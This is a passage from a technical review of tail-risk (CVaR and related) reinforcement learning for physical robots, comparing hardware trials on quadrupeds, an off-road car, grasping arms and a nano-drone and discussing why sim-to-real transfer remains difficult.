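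They acknowledge that the method can underestimate the risk of a whole run when costs at different steps are related. It is pessimistic about the robot's current state but still averages over what happens later. Suppose that 5% of runs end in a hole, where the robot knows its exact position and incurs a cost of 1 at each of ten steps. Because the current state is certain, the planner counts only the expected cost of 0.5, while the static CVaR at α = 0.1 is 5.

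## Trials of learned policies on physical robots

Most of the learned policies described so far ran only in simulation. A few research groups have trained policies for tail risk and run them on physical robots. These trials are the closest available test of whether such training protects against chance events and model error at once. The newest is from 2025, and the 2026 studies by Groom and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used only simulation.

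### A CVaR constraint on a Unitree Go2

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. They used CPPO, which sets a floor β on the CVaR and penalizes policies that fall below it through a multiplier λ, and modified it to train reliably with thousands of simulated robots.

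CPPO's penalty for a bad run is the run's shortfall divided by α, so at α = 0.05 one disastrous run can dominate a whole update. Zeng and Dixit clip the penalty in the style of PPO. (The formula as printed stops penalising an action once an update has made it more than 1 + δ times as likely, where δ is the clipping threshold, and it sets no floor on how far an update may cut the action's probability. PPO's own rule does set such a floor, so this may be a misprint.)

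The algorithm also doesn't wait for a run to finish. The simulator moves 2,048 robots forward together for a short stretch, and the algorithm adds the rewards from that stretch to the critic's estimate of the return still to come. This saves time, but the critic's estimate is an average, so a stretch counts as bad only if something went wrong during it or it left the robot in a poor state. The constraint is therefore milder than one on the static CVaR of the whole run.

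The floor β is a moving average of recent values at risk. A return's value at risk is never below its CVaR, so the policy rarely meets the constraint, and λ presumably climbs towards its cap. Training then uses an ordinary objective with a roughly fixed penalty on bad stretches.

Training used only flat ground and took about 15 minutes on one workstation. Domain randomisation varied the joint gains (how stiffly the motors pull each joint towards its target), joint damping and sensor noise. Over ten training runs at α = 0.25, the method learned more slowly than PPO at first but ended with a similar return. CPPO was unstable and slower to converge.

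Before the hardware trial, Zeng and Dixit changed the simulation in eight ways and compared PPO with CVaR policies at five values of α. They trained ten policies for each setting and ran each on 1,000 simulated robots.

| Change to the simulation | Which policies did best |
|---|---|
| Slow drift in the velocity readings | Small α; α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's return |
| Joint commands delayed by 0.05 s | Small α; α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's return |
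| Rough ground, up to 10 cm high | Small α |
| Random pushes every 5 s | Small α |
| Friction between 0.3 and 0.7 | α = 0.25 |
| 60% of sensor readings replaced by old ones | α = 0.25 |
| Joint gains between 10 and 50 | PPO |
| Ground sloping at 20 degrees | PPO |

Zeng and Dixit report a near-doubling of both the mean and the CVaR of the return for only two of the eight changes, but their abstract presents it as the general result for unseen environments. They describe the gain and slope tests as the closest to the training conditions, which would explain why PPO did best in them. That seems inconsistent with the training set-up, which had no slopes and kept the gains between 22 and 27.

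They then ran the α = 0.05, α = 0.25 and PPO policies on a physical Go2. Motion-capture cameras measured the robot's body velocity, and the researchers added the same sensor noise as in simulation. The robot walked back and forth on flat ground and had to hold 0.7 m/s on the ramp. The "grass" was artificial turf laid over soft football cones 11 cm high, and a run succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds.

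| | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat: time | 18.0 s | 15.0 s | 12.0 s |
| Ramp: success | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp: reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
| Grass: success | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Grass: time before failure | 77.0 s | 59.2 s | 64.2 s |
| Grass: reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

Zeng and Dixit state that they ran 15 experiments for each policy in each environment. The success rates do not fit that number. With 15 runs, a rate of 70% would need 10.5 successes, and 30% would need 4.5. Rounding doesn't rescue the figures either, because the nearest possible rates are 67% and 73% for the first, and 27% and 33% for the second. All the rates would fit 20 runs. (The text also has PPO earning the highest reward rate on grass, while the table has α = 0.25.)

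If each policy had 20 runs on each surface, the ramp results are fairly good evidence that moderate caution helped. The policy with α = 0.25 succeeded 14 times there and PPO succeeded 6 times. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 40. The grass results are weaker evidence that strong caution helped. The policy with α = 0.05 succeeded 17 times and PPO succeeded 11 times, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 12. The policy with α = 0.25 differed from PPO by only one run on grass.

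The policies also failed in different ways. On the ramp, the α = 0.05 policy took short steps and could not climb at all in 30% of runs, so at most 15% of runs ended in falls or other failures. The α = 0.25 policy mostly failed by drifting off the side. The PPO policy lost its balance when a foot touched something unexpected. An owner who cares mainly about avoiding broken hardware might therefore rank α = 0.05 first on the ramp too, despite its lower success rate than α = 0.25. However, at a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the α = 0.05 robot did not advance up the ramp, and it stopped when a foot caught in a hidden cone.

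PPO had the best return on the simulated slope but the worst success rate on the physical ramp, so choosing a policy for the ramp by simulated return would have picked the one that failed most often. The simulated slope was an infinite tilted plane, without the ramp's edge at the floor or sides that a robot can walk off.

### A bandit that chooses the level of caution

No value of α was best everywhere, and a robot does not know in advance what ground it will meet. Zeng and Dixit let the robot find out by trial. They treat the three policies as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The robot walks with one policy for a short episode, records the reward, and chooses again. For each policy $k$ it computes an optimistic score:

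$$\text{UCB}_k = \hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat v_k \ln(3/\delta_e)}{N_k}} + \frac{3R\ln(3/\delta_e)}{N_k}$$

$\hat\mu_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the mean and variance of the rewards so far for policy $k$, $N_k$ is the number of times the robot has used that policy, $R$ is the range of possible rewards, and $\delta_e$ is a small probability that shrinks as episodes accumulate. The robot always uses the policy with the highest score. The last two terms are large for a policy with few trials, so the robot keeps testing it until the evidence is clear.

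Zeng and Dixit ran seven trials in each environment. The bandit converged to PPO on flat ground and to α = 0.25 on the ramp, both within 5,000 time steps, a little under two minutes. As designed, it chose the policy with the highest reward rate in each environment.

On grass, the bandit dropped the most cautious policy, α = 0.05, although it had the highest success rate, and chose the other two almost equally often. The bandit compares average rewards, and the cautious policy earned the least reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their bandit does not favour a safer policy that earns less, because it uses the same reward as training.

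The short episodes make the problem worse. Each lasted ten time steps, or 0.2 seconds at the robot's 50 decisions a second, but reward over a whole attempt also depends on how long the robot stays up. Multiplying each policy's reward rate on grass by its average time before failure gives roughly 78 for α = 0.05, 67 for α = 0.25 and 70 for PPO. A bandit that scored complete 80-second runs would probably have kept the cautious policy, but it would have needed far longer than two minutes to learn, and the robot would have fallen more often in that time.

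Short episodes also make it harder to tell which policy caused a fall. If PPO puts the robot off balance and the bandit then switches to α = 0.05, the bandit attributes the low reward to α = 0.05. The method assumes that each policy's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but the robot starts each episode in the posture in which the last one ended, which violates this assumption. Zeng and Dixit identify changing terrain as a weakness and suggest counting only recent episodes, though this requires more tuning.

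### One network with three risk settings on ANYmal

Schneider and colleagues tested their DPPO policy on the physical ANYmal robot, using the Wang distortion instead of CVaR, with the risk parameter set to be cautious, neutral or bold. They commanded the robot to walk at 1.2 m/s up a step of 27 cm or 41 cm and counted refusals, failed attempts and successes.

They made 45 attempts and report that each setting had eight on the 41 cm step and seven on the 27 cm step. These two counts are probably swapped, because the percentages for the 27 cm step are all multiples of one eighth and those for the 41 cm step are all multiples of one seventh. The results below use the corrected counts.

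| Setting | 27 cm: refused | 27 cm: failed | 27 cm: succeeded | 41 cm: refused | 41 cm: failed | 41 cm: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Bold | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The robot failed to climb the high step at every setting. At the cautious setting, it mostly stood in front of the step and ignored the command to walk, while at the other two it tried and failed every time. Six refusals in seven trials against none in seven would arise by chance only about one time in 200, so the risk parameter clearly changed the physical robot's behavior. Refusing was also the right decision, because the robot could not climb the step.

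On the low step, the bold setting had the most successes and the fewest failed attempts, so it did better than the cautious setting however heavily failures are weighted. Hesitating on a step may be riskier than climbing it at speed, but each setting had only eight attempts, and a gap of five successes to two would arise by chance about one time in three. The neutral setting did worst, and Schneider and colleagues call the cautious policy's small advantage over it a slight inconsistency.

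The setting would have to change between heights of 27 cm and 41 cm, because a setting that helps at one height does harm at the other. Schneider and colleagues leave the choice of setting to a human operator or a navigation planner.

A smaller inconsistency is the sign of β. The paper defines positive β as cautious, but its table of hardware results labels β = −1.5 as cautious. The robot's behaviour matches the labels, so the error is probably in the sign. The trial shows that one network can shift between behaviours on hardware, but it had no ordinary PPO policy for comparison, so it doesn't test whether training on a distorted value makes a robot safer than training on the average.

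### The Aliengo and its artificial penalties

*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* describes a CVaR policy at α = 0.5 for the Unitree Aliengo, a four-legged robot of about 21 kg. Its designers worried that simulated walking contains too few severe failures for a critic to learn from, so they added a rare penalty. At each step where the robot's roll, pitch, joint speed, joint acceleration or joint torque exceeds a threshold, the simulator applies a large penalty with probability 0.0001. They reasoned that this barely changes the average return but has a large effect on the worst cases.

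The dual form casts doubt on this. At α = 0.5, CVaR weights each outcome at most twice as heavily as the average does. The penalty of 100 for a roll of more than 1 radian averages 0.01 per step, so it can contribute at most 0.02 under CVaR, compared with a reward of up to 5 for following the commanded speed. These penalties were probably too rare to be the main reason the policy became sturdier.

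The gains in simulation were nonetheless large. Each policy was scored by the share of an episode the robot completed before falling, with three random seeds and ten repetitions for each. On flat ground, the CVaR policy lasted 99% of the episode when carrying a fixed robot arm of about 4.5 kg, while ordinary PPO lasted 19%. With a 2 kg ball rolling about in a container, the CVaR policy lasted 96% and ordinary PPO 54%. Training PPO on a wider range of randomised conditions lowered its result with the ball to 23%. On rough ground, the CVaR policy's advantage over ordinary PPO shrank to 38% against 16% with the arm and 37% against 29% with the ball.

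The robot also had to walk off a high platform. From 40 cm, the CVaR policy landed safely 93% of the time and PPO 14%. From 45 cm, the CVaR policy's rate fell to 31%, while PPO's stayed at 14%.

The evidence from the physical Aliengo consists of photographs and video. Two sequences of photographs show the robot regaining its balance after a push and after a missed step. The paper gives no counts for these trials and no baseline on the robot, so it cannot show that CVaR caused the recoveries. The simulated results are a poor substitute for such evidence. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience (2026)*, a study of robot manipulation, found that several comparison methods did well in simulation but did not transfer reliably to hardware.

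The Aliengo controller chooses α from the spread of future returns predicted by its critic. When the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles is large, which the controller treats as a sign of danger, the robot switches from a risk-neutral policy to the CVaR one. On a simulated track with platforms and pushes, with 50 robots over ten episodes, the switching controller had higher returns than any fixed policy at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Unlike the Go2's bandit, it needs no trial and error on new ground, but it depends on a critic trained in simulation to detect danger.

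### A car that learns on the real track

Some robots learn on hardware from the start, which avoids simulator error but makes every crash during training a real one. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a 1/10-scale car to drive fast off-road. Its inputs came from a GPS receiver and motion sensors, and its reward was its speed towards the next checkpoint.

Early in training, the car's main uncertainty is about its own predictions, because its critic has had little training data. RACER therefore trains several distributional critics separately, pools their predicted distributions, and maximises the CVaR of the pooled distribution. Suppose a clean drive returns 100 and a crash returns 0. If four critics predict no chance of a crash from a manoeuvre and a fifth predicts a 50% chance, the pooled distribution has a 10% chance of a crash. Its mean is 90, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0,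 so the car avoids the manoeuvre. Averaging the five separate CVaRs would give 80. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled CVaR is never higher than this average, and that the gap is bounded by a measure of how much the critics' tails differ from the pooled distribution's.

This uncertainty is epistemic, and more driving removes it. CVaR treats it the same way as randomness, which is useful during training because the car avoids both manoeuvres that often go wrong and those it has not yet tried. A second mechanism limits the car's speed. The limit starts low and rises only as far as a gradient step on the same CVaR objective allows. An additional term in the critics' training is designed to make their predictions uncertain for actions beyond the limit.

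Stachowicz and Levine tested RACER on a figure-of-eight course against a system built on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that reuses past data efficiently.

| | SAC | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes during training | 4 | 2 |
| Crashes above 2 m/s | 2 | 0 |
| Final lap time | 5.9 s | 5.2 s |
| Final average speed | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |

RACER, the more cautious learner, ended up faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that this is because a critic trained on fewer crashes uses less of its capacity to represent them. But there were only six crashes in all, two with RACER and four with the other method. The paper's introduction says RACER cut failures "by more than half", but a drop from four to two is exactly half. If both methods were equally prone to crashing, a split at least this uneven would happen in about two out of three such comparisons. The hardware comparison also can't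 separate the effect of CVaR from that of the speed limit, which by itself would make early crashes slower and gentler.

The simulated tests show the effect of each part more clearly. They used a flat course and a bumpy one, and each figure is an average over five training runs of 250,000 steps.

| Method | Flat: rollovers | Flat: speed | Bumpy: rollovers | Bumpy: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
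| CVaR with a Gaussian critic | 253 | 2.33 m/s | 445 | 3.85 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.1 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |

With either extra part removed, the method still has fewer than half as many rollovers as SAC, so the distributional critic and its CVaR objective probably account for much of the reduction. The Gaussian critic did badly with a CVaR objective too. A Gaussian cannot represent returns that are nearly always high and occasionally very low, which are typical for a robot that either crashes or doesn't.

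Stachowicz and Levine also varied the tail fraction. (Their α is the share of outcomes left out, so their 0.9 is α = 0.1 here.) At α = 0.1 the car was faster and had far fewer rollovers than with risk-neutral training. At α = 0.05 and below, performance dropped sharply.

RACER needs a region of the action space known to be safe, such as low speed. A drone that must maintain thrust to stay airborne has no obvious equivalent. Stachowicz and Levine also say they aim to reduce crashes enough for good learning, and that a full-scale vehicle would need real safety constraints.

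### Grasping arms and a nano-drone

The oldest hardware trial also has the most repetitions. Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, added a quantile critic to QT-Opt, a method that lets a robot arm grasp objects from a bin using camera images. They trained the policies for the physical robots offline, on 559,642 grasping episodes collected with earlier policies over five months. To test each policy, seven robots each made five rounds of six grasp attempts, 210 in total. The objects were bottles, a can, a bowl, a cup and a cup sleeve.

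They tried several risk distortions, including CVaR at α = 0.25 and 0.4 and risk-averse and risk-seeking Wang settings. They report that the quantile critic grasped more reliably than ordinary QT-Opt in simulation and on the robots, and that risk-averse settings could improve performance significantly. With 210 attempts each and success rates around 80%, two policies need to differ by about eight percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The walking trials could detect only much larger differences.

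Very cautious settings sometimes made the arm end the episode immediately because of how the reward is defined. A successful grasp earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and each time step subtracts 0.01. Ignoring the time penalty, a grasp that fails with probability $p$ has a CVaR of 1 − $p$/α, or zero if $p$ exceeds α. At α = 0.25, a grasp with a 10% chance of failure scores 0.6, but grasps with failure chances of 30% and 60% both score zero. If every available grasp has more than a 25% chance of failing, the options differ only in their time penalty, so ending the episode immediately scores best. An arm trained to maximize average reward would still try the better grasp.

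Bodnar and colleagues attribute the uncertainty in their critic to the environment and the mixture of policies that gathered the data, and explicitly exclude uncertainty about the model. Because the training data came from real arms, the trial is mainly evidence about robustness to randomness rather than to model error.

The only trial in the air used a nano-drone. According to the survey *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale (2026)*, a method called ART-IQN lets the drone, which has simple laser rangefinders, adjust its own level of caution in flight. It flies fast in open space and carefully in clutter, and it succeeds more often than policies with a fixed level of caution. Zhang and colleagues explain that the method estimates uncertainty from the lower tail of the predicted returns, forecasts that uncertainty with an exponentially weighted average, and lowers α when the forecast is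 high. They object that this needs a hand-designed rule to convert uncertainty into α, and that a robot that sees little of its surroundings may get too weak a signal for any such rule.

### The results side by side

The table below collects the trials. A dash means that there is no count to report.

| Robot and task | Risk measure | Runs | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, ramp | CVaR constraint, α = 0.05 and 0.25 | 15 per policy (stated) | PPO | Success 55% and 70%, against 30% |
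| Unitree Go2, turf with hidden cones | CVaR constraint, α = 0.05 and 0.25 | 15 per policy (stated) | PPO | Success 85% and 60%, against 55% |
| ANYmal, 27 cm step | Wang | 8 per setting | Same network, neutral | Cautious 2 successes, bold 5, neutral 1 |
| ANYmal, 41 cm step | Wang | 7 per setting | Same network, neutral | No successes; cautious robot refused 6 times |
| Unitree Aliengo, pushes and missed steps | CVaR, α = 0.5 | – | None on the robot | Recoveries in photographs and video |
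| 1/10-scale car, learning to drive | CVaR with several critics | 1 training run each, apparently | SAC | 2 crashes against 4; laps 12% quicker |
| Seven arms, grasping from a bin | Several, including CVaR at α = 0.25 and 0.4 | 210 grasps per policy | QT-Opt | Quantile critic more reliable |
| Nano-drone, flight among obstacles | CVaR with changing α | – | Fixed policies | Higher success rate |

The trials support two conclusions fairly well. Training with a risk measure changes a physical robot's behavior as expected, with cautious robots walking more slowly, taking shorter steps and refusing obstacles. Moderate caution also seems to reduce failures on ground that the training did not include. The best evidence for this is the Go2's ramp trial, which covers only one robot on one ramp.

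More caution does not reliably improve performance. The Go2 did best with α = 0.25 on the ramp and α = 0.05 on the turf, and ANYmal did worse with its cautious setting than with its bold one on the low step. In the SPiDR trials described earlier, RAMU, the only policy trained with a coherent risk measure, fell in most of its runs on a Unitree Go1, although it used default settings.

### Randomisation, speed and small samples

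All three policies on the Go2, including PPO, were trained with the same domain randomisation, and the policies for ANYmal and the Aliengo were also trained with domain randomisation. These trials therefore test what a risk measure adds to randomised training. None tested a CVaR policy trained without randomisation, so they cannot show how much of the protection against model error comes from the risk measure and how much from randomisation.

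It is also unclear why a CVaR constraint should help on a ramp. The Go2's simulator had only flat ground, so unexpectedly hitting the edge of a ramp had zero probability in training, and the dual form offers no protection against such an event. The likely explanation resembles the one for Chow and colleagues' displaced obstacles. An unsteady gait performs worse in simulation when sensors are noisy and joint gains vary, so training probably favors a steadier gait, which happens to cope better with a ramp. This kind of robustness is plausible, but nobody can calculate its extent from α.

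Part of the benefit of tail-risk training might also come from moving more slowly. On flat ground, PPO finished in 12 seconds and the α = 0.05 policy in 18. A slower robot has more time to recover from a stumble, and an operator can slow down any robot by commanding a lower speed, without tail-risk training. Neither Zeng and Dixit nor Schneider and colleagues ran a risk-neutral policy at a reduced speed.

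The trials also had too few runs to measure CVaR, the quantity the policies were trained on, since at α = 0.05 the tail of 15 runs is less than one run. Zeng and Dixit report success rates instead, but even those need many runs when failures are rare. Telling a fall rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 runs of each policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Zeng and Dixit's conditions were hard enough to show large differences in a few runs, but a robot in daily use would mostly face easier conditions, where falls are rare and the tail matters most.

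Training runs are even scarcer than test runs. Two policies trained by the same method from different random seeds can walk quite differently, yet each hardware result for a legged robot seems to rest on one trained network per method. *The Open Ant* (2026) transferred a set of policies from a simulated walking robot to its physical counterpart. All of them walked in the right direction, but the policy that had performed best in simulation came sixth on the hardware. If rankings change this easily, the gap between α = 0.05 and α = 0.25 on the Go2 could come partly from the particular networks trained rather than from α. The tail-risk trials described here used far fewer training runs than *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), which compared design choices in standard reinforcement learning over more than 100 training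 runs on three kinds of physical robot.

A trial on one robot also fails to separate robustness to randomness from robustness to model error. Each run on the Go2 brought new chance events, such as where a foot landed on the ramp, but the robot's mass, motors and delays were the same in every run. The fifteen runs therefore give some evidence of how the policy handles chance events on that robot, but they contain only one sample of that kind of model error. To learn how well a policy withstands errors in the model of the robot itself, researchers would have to repeat the trial on several robots, or on the same one with its mass, battery or feet changed between runs.

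## Why transfer to a physical robot remains difficult

A CVaR objective can only prepare a robot for failures that occur in the simulator. The designer therefore needs to know which simulator errors make physical robots fail. Studies of this question have mostly found that the most harmful errors are in modeling the motors and joints, followed by contact with the ground.

### Motors, contact, wear and sensors

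In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a controller to swing a pendulum upright by driving a cart along a track. The controller worked in a noise-free simulator but broke a plastic wheel on the laboratory's cart in under two seconds. The wheel broke because the controller switched the motor from −6.5 to 9.1 volts within 0.02 seconds, which made the wheel slip. If the simulated wheel cannot slip or break, training hardly penalizes such switching, at any value of α. When Xu and Tran later added moderate noise to the simulated readings and commands, the same abrupt switching appeared in simulation too.

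The remedy was a filter that lets the voltage move only a thirtieth of the way to the requested value in each 0.01-second step. Training also randomised some of the motor's properties.

Legged robots have similar problems. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that simulating joint friction and the delay between a command and the motor's response was indispensable for the two-legged robot Bolt. Without accurate joint friction in the simulator, the robot collapsed as soon as it started. Randomising the other quantities, such as ground friction and mass, only made the policy more robust. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) likewise calls the motors a dominant source of model error, because real motors, unlike simulated ones, do not deliver every torque the policy commands.

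A simulator can also match the average of a distribution but omit its tail. *Whole-Body Inverse Dynamics MPC for Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes a four-legged robot whose planner took 12.5 milliseconds on average to compute each plan in simulation, but occasionally up to 20 on the robot. The feet also touched the ground later than the planner expected, and each time the unsupported lower leg sped up and the planner cut the torque until contact. If the simulator used a constant delay of 12.5 milliseconds, training with a CVaR objective would include no slow plans.

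Contact with the ground is harder to measure than motor behaviour. According to the review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), even small errors in the ground's stiffness, friction or shape can alter the timing of a gait enough to destabilise it. Wear and moisture change friction over time, so a laboratory measurement may be wrong a month later. One remedy is to simulate softer ground. *Learning-based legged locomotion* cites 2023 work by Choi and colleagues, who modelled terrain from beach sand to asphalt and got better walking on similar real ground than with the usual rigid contact model.

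Sensing creates another gap, because the robot's exact state is available in simulation but a physical robot has to estimate part of it. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) left pelvis position and velocity out of the score for a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1, because it has no sensor that measures them directly and the estimates were too noisy for a fair test.

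Designers can remove some of these errors by measuring them. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) presents PACE, a method that records about 20 seconds of joint movement with the robot's legs in the air. A search program then finds the simulator settings that best reproduce the recording. Each joint has four settings (rotor inertia, damping, friction and an offset in the angle reading), and the whole robot shares one delay, which makes 49 settings for a robot with 12 joints. Policies trained in the fitted simulator, without randomising the dynamics, walked on hardware at the first attempt. An ANYmal robot covered 4.12 km on a running track.

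Other errors cannot be described by a fixed set of numbers. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) therefore also considers two learned corrections, one to the joint targets and one to the motor torques. The torque correction is a tiny neural network that takes the last three joint positions and velocities. Because it runs at every simulation step, it can represent faster effects than a correction made once per action. Errors can also come from how a simulator models the leg's mechanics. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) compares three simulation models of a leg driven through parallel links. All three use the same measured motor properties and delay, so any remaining differences come from how they treat the links. According to the paper,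 such errors in the joints can carry over to the movement of the body and the forces on the ground.

PACE weakens one argument for tail objectives, because 20 seconds of measurement may correct the simulated joint friction, whereas a policy that guards against wrong friction gives up some performance. But PACE's recordings are made in the air, so they contain no information about the ground, and its demonstrations used policies without cameras. Tail objectives seem most useful for conditions the designer cannot measure in advance, such as wet leaves on a path. The trials on the Go2 and ANYmal did not compare a tail objective with a better-fitted simulator, so we don't know from them how much of the tail objective's benefit would remain if the simulator were more accurate.

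### Too few bad runs to learn from

Zeng and Dixit trained with 2,048 simulated robots at once. At α = 0.05, the tail of such a batch contains about 102 robots, but far fewer may contribute to the CVaR gradient. Suppose 1% of crossings end in a fall that costs 200 and the rest cost 20. The tail then contains about 20 falls and 82 ordinary crossings, whose cost is exactly at the threshold, so they add nothing to the gradient. The number of falls varies by four or five from batch to batch, which gives the estimated CVaR a standard error of about 8 around a true value of 56.

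In a simulator, the designer can simulate risky conditions more often, as Greenberg and colleagues' sampler does. This is a form of importance sampling, which Khor and Weng describe using for rare failures. Suppose all the falls happen on slippery floors, which make up 2% of the simulated worlds, and half the crossings there end in a fall. The designer puts half the robots on slippery floors and counts each of those runs at 1/25 of its normal weight. The batch now contains about 512 falls, and the standard error drops from 8 to about 1. The method works only if the designer already knows which conditions are dangerous.

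A distributional critic's lowest quantiles are also hard to estimate because they describe outcomes that are rare in its training data. If returns were normally distributed, estimating the lowest of 200 quantiles as accurately as the median would take about 26 times as much data. The critic is trained partly on its own predictions for the next state, so errors in the tail can spread from one state to another.

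A 2026 navigation study by Zhang and colleagues gives indirect evidence that this matters. They simulated a boat that had to steer by sonar between obstacles and invisible whirlpools. They trained a standard quantile critic on the plain average, and another critic with their own method, which varies the weights on the quantiles during training. With either critic, the boat then chose actions by the CVaR of the predictions. The table shows the share of 150 trips that reached the goal.

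| α used to choose actions | Standard critic, easy | Varied weights, easy | Standard critic, hard | Varied weights, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30.7% | 8.7% | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 94.7% | 43.3% | 82.7% |
| 0.75 | 92.0% | 96.7% | 67.3% | 81.3% |
| 1 (average) | 92.7% | 96.0% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

At α = 0.25, the boat with the standard critic ran out of time on only 1.3% of its easy trips. Its other failures were collisions or departures from the permitted area, so excessive caution alone does not explain its failures. At α = 0.5, success on the easy course was 55% with one critic and 95% with the other, so the drop in success depended on how the critic had learned as well as on α.

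Zhang and colleagues blame the information that CVaR discards. Errors in the lowest quantiles could also be the cause, as could a mismatch in the standard critic, which predicts returns as if the boat will choose its later actions by their average return, when it actually chooses them by the tail. The study does not compare the predicted quantiles with the returns that followed, which would help to separate these explanations. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, measured a critic's error on simulated walkers, but for its estimate of the average return, not the quantiles. On their four-legged "ant", the size of the error did not show which fixed α would perform best.

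The simplest remedy is a larger α, though this shrinks the perturbation budget. Both RACER, the car that learned on a real track, and the navigation policies of Groom and colleagues performed much worse when α was around 0.05 or lower.

### When the tail of the reward is not the harm

The cautious Go2 reliably avoided bad returns by not climbing the ramp, and the ANYmal did so by not taking the high step. Whether this caution is desirable depends on how well the return measures harm, and it often measures harm badly.

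In 300 simulated trials, one of Xu and Tran's later controllers never brought the pendulum near upright, but its average return was about −910, while the controllers that succeeded averaged −1,330 or lower. Its standard deviation was only about 50, so its worst trials probably scored better too, and a designer who picked controllers by CVaR would have chosen it. Every term in the reward was a penalty, and leaving the pendulum hanging for a full trial would have given a return of about −7,000. The failing trials therefore probably ended early, perhaps because the cart ran off its track, and so collected fewer penalties.

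*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) compared the tail of the reward with a direct measure of harm. It proposed a planner called CARL, which trains several neural networks to predict the robot's next state, using simulated worlds that differ in some hidden property, such as which joint is disabled. In a new world, CARL predicts many possible outcomes for each candidate sequence of actions.

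One version of CARL scores a sequence by the worst half of its predicted rewards, which is CVaR at α = 0.5. The other keeps the average reward and subtracts a penalty for the predicted probability of a catastrophe. For a simulated half-cheetah, a catastrophe was its head touching the floor. When a front foot was disabled, which had not happened in training, the best rewards after ten episodes were about 750 for the CVaR version, nearly 1,200 for a planner without caution and about 1,400 for the version that penalised catastrophes. On a simulated hand that had to rotate two balls, the CVaR version dropped the balls more often than the planner without caution.

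So designers should define harm separately from the task reward, as SPiDR does with its cost limit. This requires labels for harmful states, which a simulator can supply, and a predictor that still detects those states on the real robot.

The harm signal also needs to measure severity, or CVaR adds little. Suppose a fall counts as 1 and any other run as 0. If the fall rate $p$ is below α, the CVaR is $p/\alpha$, so CVaR ranks policies in the same order as the fall rate, and a limit on CVaR is just a stricter limit on average harm. CVaR can change the ranking when a stumble counts as 1 and a fall down the stairs as 50.

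### Setting α on unfamiliar ground

The best α on the Go2 differed between the ramp and the turf, and an operator sending a robot to a new site does not know what kind of ground it will cross. Several methods therefore change α while the robot moves.

Schubert and colleagues argue for this with a small grid world in which wind can turn the agent towards lava. They computed one critic for a light south wind and used it with ten values of α under other winds. The best value was 0.1 in one new wind and 0.9 in another. However, they tested each value in only 100 episodes. Under a light east wind, where failures were most common, the best value failed 34% of the time and the worst 49%. Ten identical policies that each failed 44% of the time would typically show a gap of about 15 points by chance. Chance could also explain the smaller gap under a light north wind, so the grid world does not show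 that the best α depends on the wind.

The results from simulated walkers are better evidence. When friction and mass varied by up to 20% between episodes, α = 0.75 was the worst fixed value for the ant but the best for a hopper.

Their method, Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA), sets α from how familiar the robot's situation is. It uses two neural networks that receive the same state. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on the states that the robot visits. The learner's error $u$, scaled by its running average, is small in familiar states and large in new ones. ARA then sets

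$$\alpha = e^{-u}$$

An error of zero gives α = 1, an average error gives 0.37 and three times the average gives 0.05. On the ant, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than that of any fixed α. On the hopper, it equalled the best fixed α. On a harder two-legged course, ARA's average return was similar to that of the other methods, but it failed about a quarter as often as the risk-neutral agent and as little as a seventh as often as a fixed-α agent. All of these tests were in simulation, with five training runs per method.

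The nano-drone controller in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) becomes more cautious when its critic predicts a wide spread among the worst returns. A rule by Lin and colleagues lowers the CVaR level α as the nearest obstacle gets closer. *DRL-ORA* (2023) sets the level from the agent's uncertainty about its own model, on the reasoning that a fixed level is too cautious once the agent has learned more.

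| Method | What sets α | What the designer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| ARA | How unfamiliar the state is | New states are dangerous and familiar ones are not |
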